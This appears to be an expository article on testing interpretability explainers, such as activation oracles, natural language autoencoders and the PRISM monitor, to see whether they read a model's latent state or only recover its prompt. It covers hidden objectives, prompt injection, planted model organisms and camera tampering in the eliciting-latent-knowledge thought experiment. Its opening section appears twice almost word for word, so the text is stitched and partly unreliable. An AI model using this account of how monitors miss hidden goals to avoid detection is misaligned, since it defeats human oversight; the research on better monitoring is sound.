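# Testing whether interpretability tools read a model's internal state or only repeat its stated task

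## What internal-state explainers are and what they can answer from

An internal-state explainer is a tool that takes the numbers a language model (the target model) computes while processing text and describes them in words. The explainer is usually a second language model, and papers also call it a verbalizer, an oracle, a decoder or an interpreter. Researchers want such tools because a model's output doesn't fully show how the model produced it. A model can apply a criterion that never appears in its reply, or hold a fact that its developers trained it not to reveal. Developers already use explainers on commercial systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using one in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model was treating a scenario as a test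 without stating this in its output.

Explainers are hard to check because language models are good at guessing. Suppose a target model receives a letter in French and a request to translate it. An explainer could correctly answer "The model is translating a letter" either by reading the target's computation or by guessing the prompt and repeating it, and the answer doesn't show which it did. A test must therefore use cases where the target's computation differs from what the prompt suggests. Building such cases requires some understanding of what an explainer receives and how it uses that input.

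### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At every layer two components each add something to the vector at each token position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the update is

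$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention component, Attn, brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is its input after attention's output has been added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Most explainers read its value at one layer, either at a single token position or across a run of positions. From here on, "activations" refers to those values.

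Since each layer adds to the sum, the activation at a given word holds traces of the word itself, earlier words that attention has carried over, and whatever the model has computed from them. The *latent state* is what the activations actually carry at that point, that is, the fact, goal, criterion or intermediate result the model is working with. It varies from place to place within a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained explainers at two depths of a model with a planted motive. The explainer two thirds of the way up did not name the motive, but the one just below the midpoint did.

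A latent state can also exist even if the explainer cannot report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an explainer can put into words. An explainer's failure to mention a state is therefore weak evidence that the state was absent.

### How an explainer turns activations into words

The general procedure uses two prompts, which *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls the target prompt and the oracle prompt. The tester runs the target model on the target prompt and saves the activations at chosen positions. The tester then gives the explainer the oracle prompt, which contains placeholder tokens, usually followed by a question. As the explainer processes the placeholders, the tester's code inserts the saved activations there, and the explainer then generates text as usual. The explainer never receives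 the target prompt as text, so its only information about that prompt comes from the activations, which may contain a good deal of it.

The oldest methods in common use need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, patch an activation into a second prompt and rely on the language model's existing ability to continue text. Barez and colleagues give the example of an elicitation prompt that repeats each item, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". If the tester overwrites the vector at the question mark with an activation from elsewhere, the model continues the pattern by producing a word for whatever that activation holds. An ordinary model was not trained on such vectors in that position, so the decoding can distort or lose part of what the activation held.

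The obvious remedy is to train the explainer. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built a dataset of questions and answers about activations. They give the target model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an unrelated question such as "What color is the sky?", and the target replies in pirate dialect. A separate language model writes a question about this behaviour (how will the assistant speak?) and its answer (like a pirate). The explainer, which starts as a copy of the target, learns to give that answer from the target's activations. The full dataset has 16,732 examples. They noticed that an explainer with access to activations over the instruction could simply read off the instruction's words, so for part of the training they supplied only the activations over the unrelated question. The task is still possible because attention carries enough of the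 instruction forward into those activations. But the correct answer in training still comes from the prompt, so an explainer that gets very good at recovering instructions from later activations would score well.

Activation oracles keep the question-and-answer format and widen the training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and some from seven classification tasks recast as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The rest are context prediction: given activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens, the explainer must produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Jakkli and colleagues, in the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, put this share at roughly 600,000 examples, so well over half of the training consists of practice in recovering text near the inspected position. The insertion step is

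$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the target's activation and $h_i$ is the explainer's own vector at the $i$-th placeholder. The target's activation keeps its direction but takes on the length of the vector it joins, which lets one explainer handle activations from different layers. A typical use is the game of Taboo. The experimenters fine-tune a target to hint at a secret word, say "tree", without ever writing it, and then ask the oracle for the word.

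Natural language autoencoders dispense with questions and labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the target model together. One, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and must rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

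by adjusting the reconstructor directly and by rewarding the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, for descriptions from which the rebuilding goes well. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 corresponds to always guessing the average activation and 1 to perfect reconstruction; their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev arrived independently at a close relative, which *Cycle consistent activation oracles* compares to translating a sentence into another language and back.

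Reconstructing an activation from a description does not fully establish that the description is honest. A description that quoted the input text word for word could let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, because the reconstructor is made from the same model and can process the text again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see partial quotation, but they argue that full quotation is impossible in their set-up because descriptions stay under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. They also find invented details at a substantial rate, such as the name of a historical source that the text did not mention. The verbalizer's training starts with learning to summarize the preceding text, before reinforcement learning begins.

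### Where a correct answer can come from

In a hypothetical test, a tester gives a target model two student essays and asks it to pick the one with the clearer argument. The tester records the model's activations around the verdict and asks an explainer what the model is doing. The explainer outputs, "The model is choosing the essay with the clearer argument." We can assume this is true of an ordinary model, but the sentence could still have come from at least five sources.

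Users of the tool hope that the explainer answers from the latent state. In that case, the activations carry some comparison of the two arguments, and the explainer puts that comparison into words.

The explainer could also produce the same answer from the words near the inspected position. If the instruction comes at the end of the prompt, "clearer argument" is only a few tokens before the activation, and context prediction trains the explainer to recover nearby tokens. Jakkli and colleagues give an example from mathematical reasoning, where the text just before the inspected token mentions modular arithmetic and the explainer reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. That report may reflect the model's uncertainty, or it may only reflect the mention of modular arithmetic in the text.

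An explainer can still recover the gist of the prompt from a position far from the instruction, because attention carries it forward. It can then infer that the input was a request to compare essays, and that an assistant with such a request compares them by the quality of their arguments. This is usually called *text inversion*, which means recovering the input text from the activations and then reasoning from that text. Some authors apply the term mainly to paraphrasing neighbouring words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that any black-box tool could do the reasoning equally well. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion on purpose. An "inverter" first reconstructs a text from the activation without access to any question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. This is a reasonable way to find out what text an activation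 encodes, but the answer can draw only on the reconstructed text and the answering model's prior knowledge.

When the tester takes activations from the target's reply, the explainer can also draw on what the reply says. If the target has written "Essay B, because its reasoning is easier to follow," the activations carry those words and the explainer can repeat them. Replies often reveal a lot. Pan and colleagues had a target imitate famous people, hid the instruction, and asked GPT-4 to name the person from the dialogue alone. On the easier of two lists, GPT-4 came within 2.7 percentage points of their explainer. A reply can also give a reason that played no part in the decision, and an explainer that repeats that reason will be wrong.

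Finally, the explainer may answer from its own knowledge. It is a language model, so it can guess the answer to "which quality is the model judging in these essays?" from what it learned about essay competitions in training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) counts this as a separate confound from text inversion, because the explainer need not use the activations at all. The problem is worse when the explainer and target are copies of the same model. They have learned the same facts from the same data, so when the explainer states a fact they both learned, this does not show that it read the fact from the target.

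Knowledge of this kind can also combine with information the explainer reads from the activations. Anthropic's summary of the activation-oracle work describes a hypothetical target model that has represented several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An explainer trained to report demographics might read those details from the activations and make the inference itself. Its statement that "the model thinks the user is Irish" would then be false, even though every detail behind it came from the target. I can't place this case neatly in a list of sources, and testers should expect it in practice.

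## What internal-state explainers are and what they can answer from

An internal-state explainer is a tool that describes in words the numbers a language model, called the target model, computes while processing text. The explainer is usually a second language model, also called a verbalizer, an oracle, a decoder or an interpreter. Researchers want such tools because a model's output doesn't fully show how the model produced it. A model can apply a criterion that never appears in its reply, or encode a fact that its developers trained it not to reveal. Developers already use explainers on commercial systems. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used one to look for signs that the model was treating a scenario as a test without stating this in its output (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*,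 2026).

Explainers are hard to check because language models are good at guessing. Suppose a target model is given a letter in French and asked to translate it. An explainer could correctly answer "The model is translating a letter" either by reading the target's computation or by inferring the prompt and repeating it, and the answer would not show which it did. A test therefore needs cases in which the target's computation differs from what the prompt suggests. Building such cases requires some understanding of what an explainer receives as input and how it uses that input.

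### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At every layer two components each add something to the vector at each token position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the update is

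$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention component, Attn, brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately, and its input $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention's output has been added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Most explainers read activations from it at one layer, and at either a single token position or several consecutive ones.

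Since each layer adds to the sum, the activation at a given word holds traces of the word itself, earlier words that attention has carried over, and whatever the model has computed from them. The *latent state* is the fact, goal, criterion or intermediate result that the activations actually carry at that point and that the model is working with. It varies from place to place inside one model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained explainers at two depths of a model with a planted motive. The explainer trained just below the midpoint named the motive, but the one trained two thirds of the way up did not.

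A model can also have a latent state that the explainer cannot report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an explainer can put into words. If an explainer fails to mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that the activation does not represent it.

### How an explainer turns activations into words

The general procedure uses two prompts, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call the target prompt and the oracle prompt in *Activation Oracles*. The tester runs the target model on the target prompt and saves the activations at chosen positions. The oracle prompt goes to the explainer and contains placeholder tokens, usually followed by a question. As the explainer processes the placeholders, the tester's code inserts the saved activations there, and the explainer then generates text as usual. The explainer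 never receives the target prompt as text, so anything it recovers of that prompt must come through the activations, though it can recover a good deal this way.

The simplest methods need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, patch an activation into a second prompt and rely on a language model's existing ability to continue text. Barez and colleagues give the example of the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", in which each item is repeated. If the tester replaces the vector at the question mark with an activation from elsewhere, the model continues the pattern by producing a word for whatever that activation represents. The decoding can distort or lose part of the content because an ordinary model has never processed such vectors in that position.

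The obvious remedy is to train the explainer. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) introduces a dataset of 16,732 examples for training an explainer to answer questions about activations. An example starts with an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an unrelated question such as "What color is the sky?", which the target model answers in pirate dialect. A separate language model then writes a question about this behaviour (how will the assistant speak?) and its answer (like a pirate). The explainer starts as a copy of the target and learns to give that answer from the target's activations. An explainer with access to activations over the instruction could simply read off the instruction's words, so for part of the training *LatentQA* withholds those and supplies only the activations over the question about the sky. The task is still possible because attention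 carries enough information about the instruction into these later activations. But the correct answer still follows from the prompt, so an explainer that became very good at recovering instructions from later activations would score well.

Activation oracles keep the question-and-answer format and widen the training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and some from seven classification tasks recast as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The rest are context prediction: given activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens, the explainer must produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Jakkli and colleagues, in the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, put context prediction at roughly 600,000 examples, so more than half of the training is practice in recovering text near the inspected position. The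 insertion step is

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the target's activation and $h_i$ is the explainer's own vector at the $i$-th placeholder. The target's activation keeps its direction but takes on the length of the vector it joins, which lets one explainer handle activations from different layers. A typical use is the game of Taboo. The experimenters fine-tune a target to hint at a secret word, say "tree", without ever writing it, and then ask the oracle for the word.

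Natural language autoencoders dispense with questions and labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together, both of which start from the target's own weights. One, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and must rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

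by adjusting the reconstructor directly and by rewarding the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, for descriptions from which the rebuilding goes well. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 corresponds to always guessing the average activation and 1 to perfect reconstruction; their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev arrived independently at a close relative, which *Cycle consistent activation oracles* likens to translating from one language into another and back.

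Rebuilding an activation from a description does not fully establish that the description reports what the activation contained. A description that quoted the input word for word could also work, because the reconstructor comes from the same model and can process the text again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see partial quotation, but they argue that full quotation is impossible in their set-up because descriptions stay under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. They also find invented details at a substantial rate, such as the name of a historical source that the text did not mention. Before reinforcement learning begins, the verbalizer has already learned to summarize the preceding text.

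### Where a correct answer can come from

In an invented example, a tester gives a target model two student essays and asks it to pick the one with the clearer argument. The tester records activations around the verdict and asks an explainer what the model is doing. The explainer answers, "The model is choosing the essay with the clearer argument." Even if this is true for an ordinary model, the sentence could have come from at least five sources.

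The user hopes the explainer answers from the latent state. In that case, the activations carry some comparison of the two arguments, and the explainer puts it into words.

The explainer could also give the same answer from the words next to the inspected position. If the instruction comes at the end of the prompt, "clearer argument" is only a few tokens before the activation, and context prediction trains the explainer to recover nearby tokens. Jakkli and colleagues give an example from mathematical reasoning in which the text just before the inspected token mentions modular arithmetic, and the explainer reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. That report may reflect actual uncertainty in the model or only the nearby mention of modular arithmetic.

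An explainer can recover the gist of the prompt even from a position far from the instruction, because attention carries it forward. If the gist is a request to compare essays, the explainer can then infer how an assistant would be expected to behave. Recovering the input text from the activations and then reasoning from that text is usually called *text inversion*, though some authors apply the term mainly to paraphrasing neighbouring words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that any black-box tool could do the reasoning step equally well. One recent method does text inversion on purpose. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an "inverter" first reconstructs a text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. This is a reasonable way to find out what text an activation encodes, but the answer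 can draw only on the reconstructed text and on what the answering model had already learned.

When the tester takes activations from the target's reply, the explainer can also draw on what the target wrote. If the target has written "Essay B, because its reasoning is easier to follow," the activations carry traces of those words, and the explainer can repeat them. Replies often reveal a lot. Pan and colleagues had a target imitate famous people under a hidden instruction and asked GPT-4 to name the person from the dialogue alone. On the easier of two lists, GPT-4 came within 2.7 percentage points of their explainer. A reply can also give a reason that played no part in the decision, and an explainer that repeats the reply will repeat that error.

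Finally, the explainer may answer from its own knowledge. Any language model could give the obvious answer to "Which quality is the model judging in these essays?" without seeing activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) treats this as a confound related to text inversion but distinct from it, because the explainer need not use the activations at all. The confound is especially hard to rule out when the explainer and target are copies of one model. Both have learned the same facts from the same data, so the explainer can state one of those facts without reading it from the target.

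An explainer can combine this kind of knowledge with information it reads from the activations. In its summary of the activation-oracle work, Anthropic imagines a target that has registered several details about a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An explainer trained to report demographics might read those details from the activations and draw the conclusion itself. Its report that "the model takes the user to be Irish" would then be false, even though every detail behind it came from the target.

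An explainer ought to add *privileged* information, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* as information one can get by inspecting the target's internals but not through black-box access such as prompting. A *text-only baseline* checks for this by having a model answer the same question given the text but no activations. If the baseline does as well as the explainer, the question did not require privileged information, regardless of what the explainer used.

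### Mismatch cases and matched twins

Now change the essay example. Someone has fine-tuned the target so that it always picks the essay with more commas, while its replies go on praising clear reasoning. The *stated task*, meaning what the prompt asks and what a reader of the prompt would expect the model to do, is the same as before. The latent state is different. "The model is choosing the essay with the clearer argument" has become false, yet the nearby words, the whole prompt, the visible reply and ordinary background knowledge all still lead to it. An explainer that reports a count of commas has very probably read something from inside. (Essay length would be a poorer choice of hidden criterion. A bias towards long texts is a familiar fault in models that act as judges, so an explainer could guess it.)

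This is a *mismatch case*, a test item where the stated task and the independently verified latent state call for different answers from the explainer. "Independently" means that the evidence for the comma rule comes from a source other than the explainer being tested. The fine-tuned target is a *model organism*, a model that researchers have given a hidden fact, goal or habit so they can check explanations against it.

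Each mismatch case needs a *matched twin*, a paired item on which the latent state is the ordinary one. Here the twin is the same prompt run on the target before fine-tuning, and the right answer is "the clearer argument". Without the twin, an explainer that reported commas for every pair of essays would appear highly accurate. A twin can also hold the inspected words fixed instead of the prompt. Jakkli and colleagues collected phrases such as "That means we only need to", which a target writes both when a geometry problem is complete and when a necessary measurement is missing. The target's latent state should differ between the two cases.

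"Mismatch case" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Papers use the terms "text-inversion controls" and "privileged information", but neither means quite the same thing. In the Taboo game, the secret word is privileged information, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so an explainer that works from the prompt has little evidence and its wrong guess could be almost anything. In the essay case, the prompt suggests one particular wrong answer, so the tester can write that answer down beforehand and count how often the explainer gives it.

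## Why tests fail when the prompt already gives the answer

Suppose a target model follows its prompt on all thousand items in a test, and a tester runs two explainers on those items. A state reader puts the model's latent state into words, while a task repeater recovers the prompt from the activations and repeats the task it finds there. The latent state and the stated task imply the same answer on every item, so both explainers score 100%. Adding more items of this kind or using a stricter judge won't separate the explainers, because their answers are always the same. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that two hypotheses about how the explainer works predict the same results, so the results can't show which one is right.

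### How the share of mismatch cases limits a score

The two explainers disagree only on mismatch cases. Let $q$ be the share of test items that are mismatch cases. A perfect task repeater gets every ordinary item right and every mismatch case wrong, so it scores $1 - q$. A real explainer may do some of each. Suppose it reads the state with probability $r$ on any given item and otherwise repeats the task. It is right on ordinary items either way, but on a mismatch case it is right only when it reads the state. Its expected score is therefore

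$$S = (1-q) + qr = 1 - q(1-r)$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = 1 - \frac{1-S}{q}$$

If $q$ is zero, the score is 1 whatever $r$ is, which is the situation of the thousand ordinary items.

If 5% of a test's items are mismatch cases and an explainer scores 97%, then $r = 1 - 0.03/0.05 = 0.4$. Under this model, the explainer repeated the task 60% of the time despite its high score. A tool that never read the state would have scored 95%.

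The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in $S$. Dividing by $q$ multiplies them by twenty here, so an error of two percentage points in $S$ moves $r$ by 0.4. A score of 95% would mean that the explainer never reads the state, and a score of 99% would mean that it does so 80% of the time. Two-point errors are common. With 300 test items, sampling error alone can shift a score of 97% by about two points either way (95% margin). The formula is also only right if the explainer makes no mistakes on ordinary items. If it gets 2% of those wrong for unrelated reasons, a score of 97% implies $r = 0.78$. In a test where half the items are mismatch cases, a two-point error in $S$ moves $r$ by only 0.04.

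A tester who knows which items are mismatch cases can score them separately, and the accuracy on them estimates $r$ directly. This keeps mistakes on ordinary items out of the estimate, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few mismatch cases. If five per cent of 300 items are mismatch cases, there are only 15, and each one moves the estimate by almost 0.07.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

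The same problem arises earlier, when developers train an explainer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is an early statement of the problem. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

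To extract this information, the developers add a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for human labellers to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. When the video falsely shows the diamond in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. But the training data contains only situations that people judge correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on it. They therefore have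 the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and which one training produces depends on something else, such as which is easier to compute.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a labeller is ever fooled, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not.

For explainers, the prompt corresponds to the video. An explainer that works by text inversion is the counterpart of the human simulator, because it recovers what an observer could see and infers the rest. The point about labelling mistakes also applies. If the target ignored its instruction in some LatentQA training example, the label would still describe the instruction, and training would penalise an explainer that reported what the target was actually doing.

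One remedy is to find data on which the two reporters disagree. The report proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label what really happened. A planted mismatch case works the same way, because the label comes from whoever arranged the facts, not from an observer. Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample to this proposal. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could exploit, and the operator uses flaw number 9, which the observer didn't think to check. A reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks for all hundred, would get the label right from the video and the actions alone.

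This counterexample matters for testing explainers too. For the target model that secretly prefers essays with more commas, the inspected text might contain twenty verdicts that all favor the essay with more commas. A careful enough reader could infer the rule from that text, so an explainer's correct answer would not be evidence that it had read the model's internal state. A mismatch case has to remain a mismatch even for a very good reader of the text.

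The report also considers giving the human labellers AI assistance and having them adopt a better model of the world, and it finds a counterexample to each. Its standard is strict, since one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, and the predictor may understand things that no human does. Testing present-day explainers is easier because testers can plant a state in the target themselves and need correct labels only for the cases they have built.

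Another possible test is whether the answers change when the internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for this sensitivity and explains why it would not be enough. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a situation consistent with the video. Its answers would then change whenever the state changed, but they would not describe that state.

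When the model's internal state changes, the explainer's answer has to change to match it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the secret-word game Taboo. Three fine-tuned versions of one base model received the same user message, and the explainer gave three different answers. Text inversion cannot account for the differences, because the text was the same each time. But a change of random seed could also produce different answers, so it also matters whether each answer names the word planted in that version.

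### What a model scores without any activations

Li and colleagues investigated whether existing tests have this weakness. They used feature extraction, a task that earlier work had used to evaluate explainers. Each item combines a snippet of text about a subject with a question about a related fact. For example, the snippet mentions the iPhone 4s, the question is which company developed it, and the correct answer is Apple. The task has 3,636 items across six categories of fact. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens of output.

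The experiment compared three ways of answering. An explainer trained on LatentQA received the activations for the whole snippet. Patchscopes received a single activation. The zero-shot baseline was the ordinary model, which received the snippet and question as text but no activations. In every condition, the answering model was the same type as the target, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

If the task required privileged information, the baseline, which has no access to the target model's internals, should have done worse. Instead, it did at least as well on average as both the trained explainer and Patchscopes. On Llama, the baseline and the trained explainer both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained explainer 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. The baseline's lead on Ministral means little in itself, because about three quarters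 of it comes from a single category, naming the constellation a star belongs to.

On Llama, the trained explainer beat the baseline by a statistically significant 7 to 8 points in the two categories about athletes, a difference hidden by the averages. This could be a sign of privileged information, but the explainer was also trained to give short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. Li and colleagues raise this problem for their other text-based comparisons, and it applies here too.

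The baseline shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but not that an explainer, which receives only activations, could recover that text. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They first trained an *inversion model* to reconstruct a passage from the activations it produces in the target, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. They then used it to reconstruct the feature-extraction snippets, which were not in its training data, and gave the reconstructed text to a language model that answered the questions without any activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* later built the same two steps into a tool.

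With the activations from every token, the reconstruction was almost perfect, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The table compares the resulting accuracy on Llama with that of the trained explainer and of the model that read the original text.

| Fact to name | Trained explainer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
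| Country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two text-only columns differ by at most one point, so almost none of the information that mattered for these questions was lost in passing through the activations.

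A single activation holds much less of the text. The better of two inversion models scored only 13 on BLEU. It tended to keep a sentence's form but change the details, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on these reconstructions matched or beat Patchscopes in three of the six categories. This comparison favored Patchscopes, because Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each layer of the answering model in turn and counted an item as correct if any output contained the answer. When they limited Patchscopes to one source layer and one insertion layer, answers based on the reconstructions did better in five categories and came within a point in the sixth.

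The trained explainer may reconstruct the text, or it may read facts about Apple that the target retrieved while processing the snippet. The experiments show that the score cannot distinguish between these, since either method could produce it. Li and colleagues point out that feature extraction still has a narrower use, because a low score would suggest that information about the input had been lost during processing. To test whether an explainer reports the target's knowledge or its own, they built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people whose details only the target has learned.

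One response to results like these is to ask questions that the text does not answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces LatentQA with a dataset built from a target model's written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. It is instructed to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausible to answer from the activations there. Training on these questions raised the explainer's score on a new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This is a sensible way to reduce the problem, but some questions may still be easy to answer from the text despite the instruction, because a continuation is often predictable from what precedes it. A text-only baseline is therefore still necessary.

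### PRISM and instructions the target may not be following

Feature extraction is a fairly artificial task. A more practical use of explainers is monitoring, where an operator wants to know which instructions an AI agent is acting on, which might include some that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for this purpose. They describe its output as a list of the instructions, constraints, prohibitions and subgoals currently steering the target.

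PRISM reads activations from the last 128 tokens of the target's response, at one middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B. It receives no question and always produces a bulleted list. A language model judge compares this list with a reference list and computes two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of reference instructions that appear in PRISM's list. The *hallucination rate* is the share of PRISM's bullets that have no support. In training, PRISM first learns to imitate the reference lists, then undergoes reinforcement learning with a reward that combines both numbers and penalizes lists that are much too long or too short.

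The test set has 1,000 prompts in four equal groups. Two groups are harmless, one with ordinary requests and the other with requests that set detailed constraints on role, style or format. In the hidden-objective group, a system prompt gives the target a goal, such as steering students towards a particular course, and tells it to conceal that goal. In the injection group, the user asks the target to process a document that contains an attacker's instruction. Neither adversarial type appeared in training.

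Gressel and colleagues compared PRISM with earlier explainers and with GPT-5.5, which received the text of the target's response but not the target's activations. The table shows coverage for PRISM, GPT-5.5, and an activation oracle that they retrained on the same target.

| Test prompts | PRISM | Activation oracle | GPT-5.5, response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.970 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
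| Detailed constraints | 0.738 | 0.398 | 0.444 |
| Hidden objectives | 0.601 | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Injected instructions | 0.671 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

PRISM's average hallucination rate was 0.014. Coverage is a fairer way to compare it with GPT-5.5 than overall reward, on which GPT-5.5 ranks last at 0.361, against 0.736 for PRISM. On ordinary requests, GPT-5.5 recovered 92% of the reference instructions and invented nothing, but the length penalty alone reduced its reward to 0.396.

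PRISM has higher coverage than GPT-5.5, a strong reader of the response, and scores 0.740 to 0.546 when only covert or injected instructions are counted. So the activations over the response carry information about the prompt that GPT-5.5 did not find in the response. The activation oracle recovered less than GPT-5.5 in every group, even though it had access to the target's internals.

But GPT-5.5 never saw the prompt. Gressel and colleagues made the reference lists by asking Qwen3.5-9B to list the instructions in each prompt, and told it not to add any that were only implied. A text-only baseline that saw the prompt could do the same, and would presumably score close to the maximum. PRISM's lead over GPT-5.5 therefore shows that it recovers information about the prompt, but is not evidence that it recovers anything more.

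The design doesn't test whether the target followed each instruction on the list. Gressel and colleagues audited 180 of the reference bullets from the training data and judged 176 correct, but "correct" means only that the instruction was in the prompt. The rubric for human annotators likewise gives credit for instructions that the model received, not for behaviour that it happened to show. An explainer that lists an instruction the target ignored gets full credit for coverage and no hallucination penalty, because any support in the prompt is enough. PRISM sometimes reports requirements that the target follows without an explicit instruction, such as being polite. The judge doesn't count these as hallucinations, but they add nothing to coverage because the reference lists exclude them.

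In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an unofficial Instagram interface that would get around official restrictions, and listed several requirements for it. The target refused and explained the risks. PRISM listed the user's requirements and scored 7 out of 7. The two other explainers reported that the assistant had instructions to explain the risks of such tools, and both scored 0. Their reports are wrong as descriptions of the user's request, but they are much closer than PRISM's to what the target was doing. Gressel and colleagues defend the scoring by arguing that an auditor needs to see what an attacker asked for, even when the target refused. That is a reasonable goal for an audit tool, but it is different from finding out what is steering the model.

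Further evidence comes from two public benchmarks left out of the main test because the target nearly always refused. It complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and with 9 of 300 from DeceptionBench. PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions in WildJailbreak and 87.1% in DeceptionBench. In the main test, where the target did not refuse, it recovered 65.2% of injected instructions and 82.8% of hidden objectives. The prompts differ between these sets, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if PRISM mainly reported the instructions that the target was acting on, one would expect its recovery rates to fall steeply where the target acted on almost none of them, and they did not.

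The main test does not settle the question either. Gressel and colleagues kept only adversarial prompts to which the target gave a substantive response, which excludes refusals but not responses that complete the user's task and ignore the injection. For example, if an email contains an instruction to recommend a product, and the target summarises the email accurately without recommending anything, the response is substantive but the reference list still includes the recommendation.

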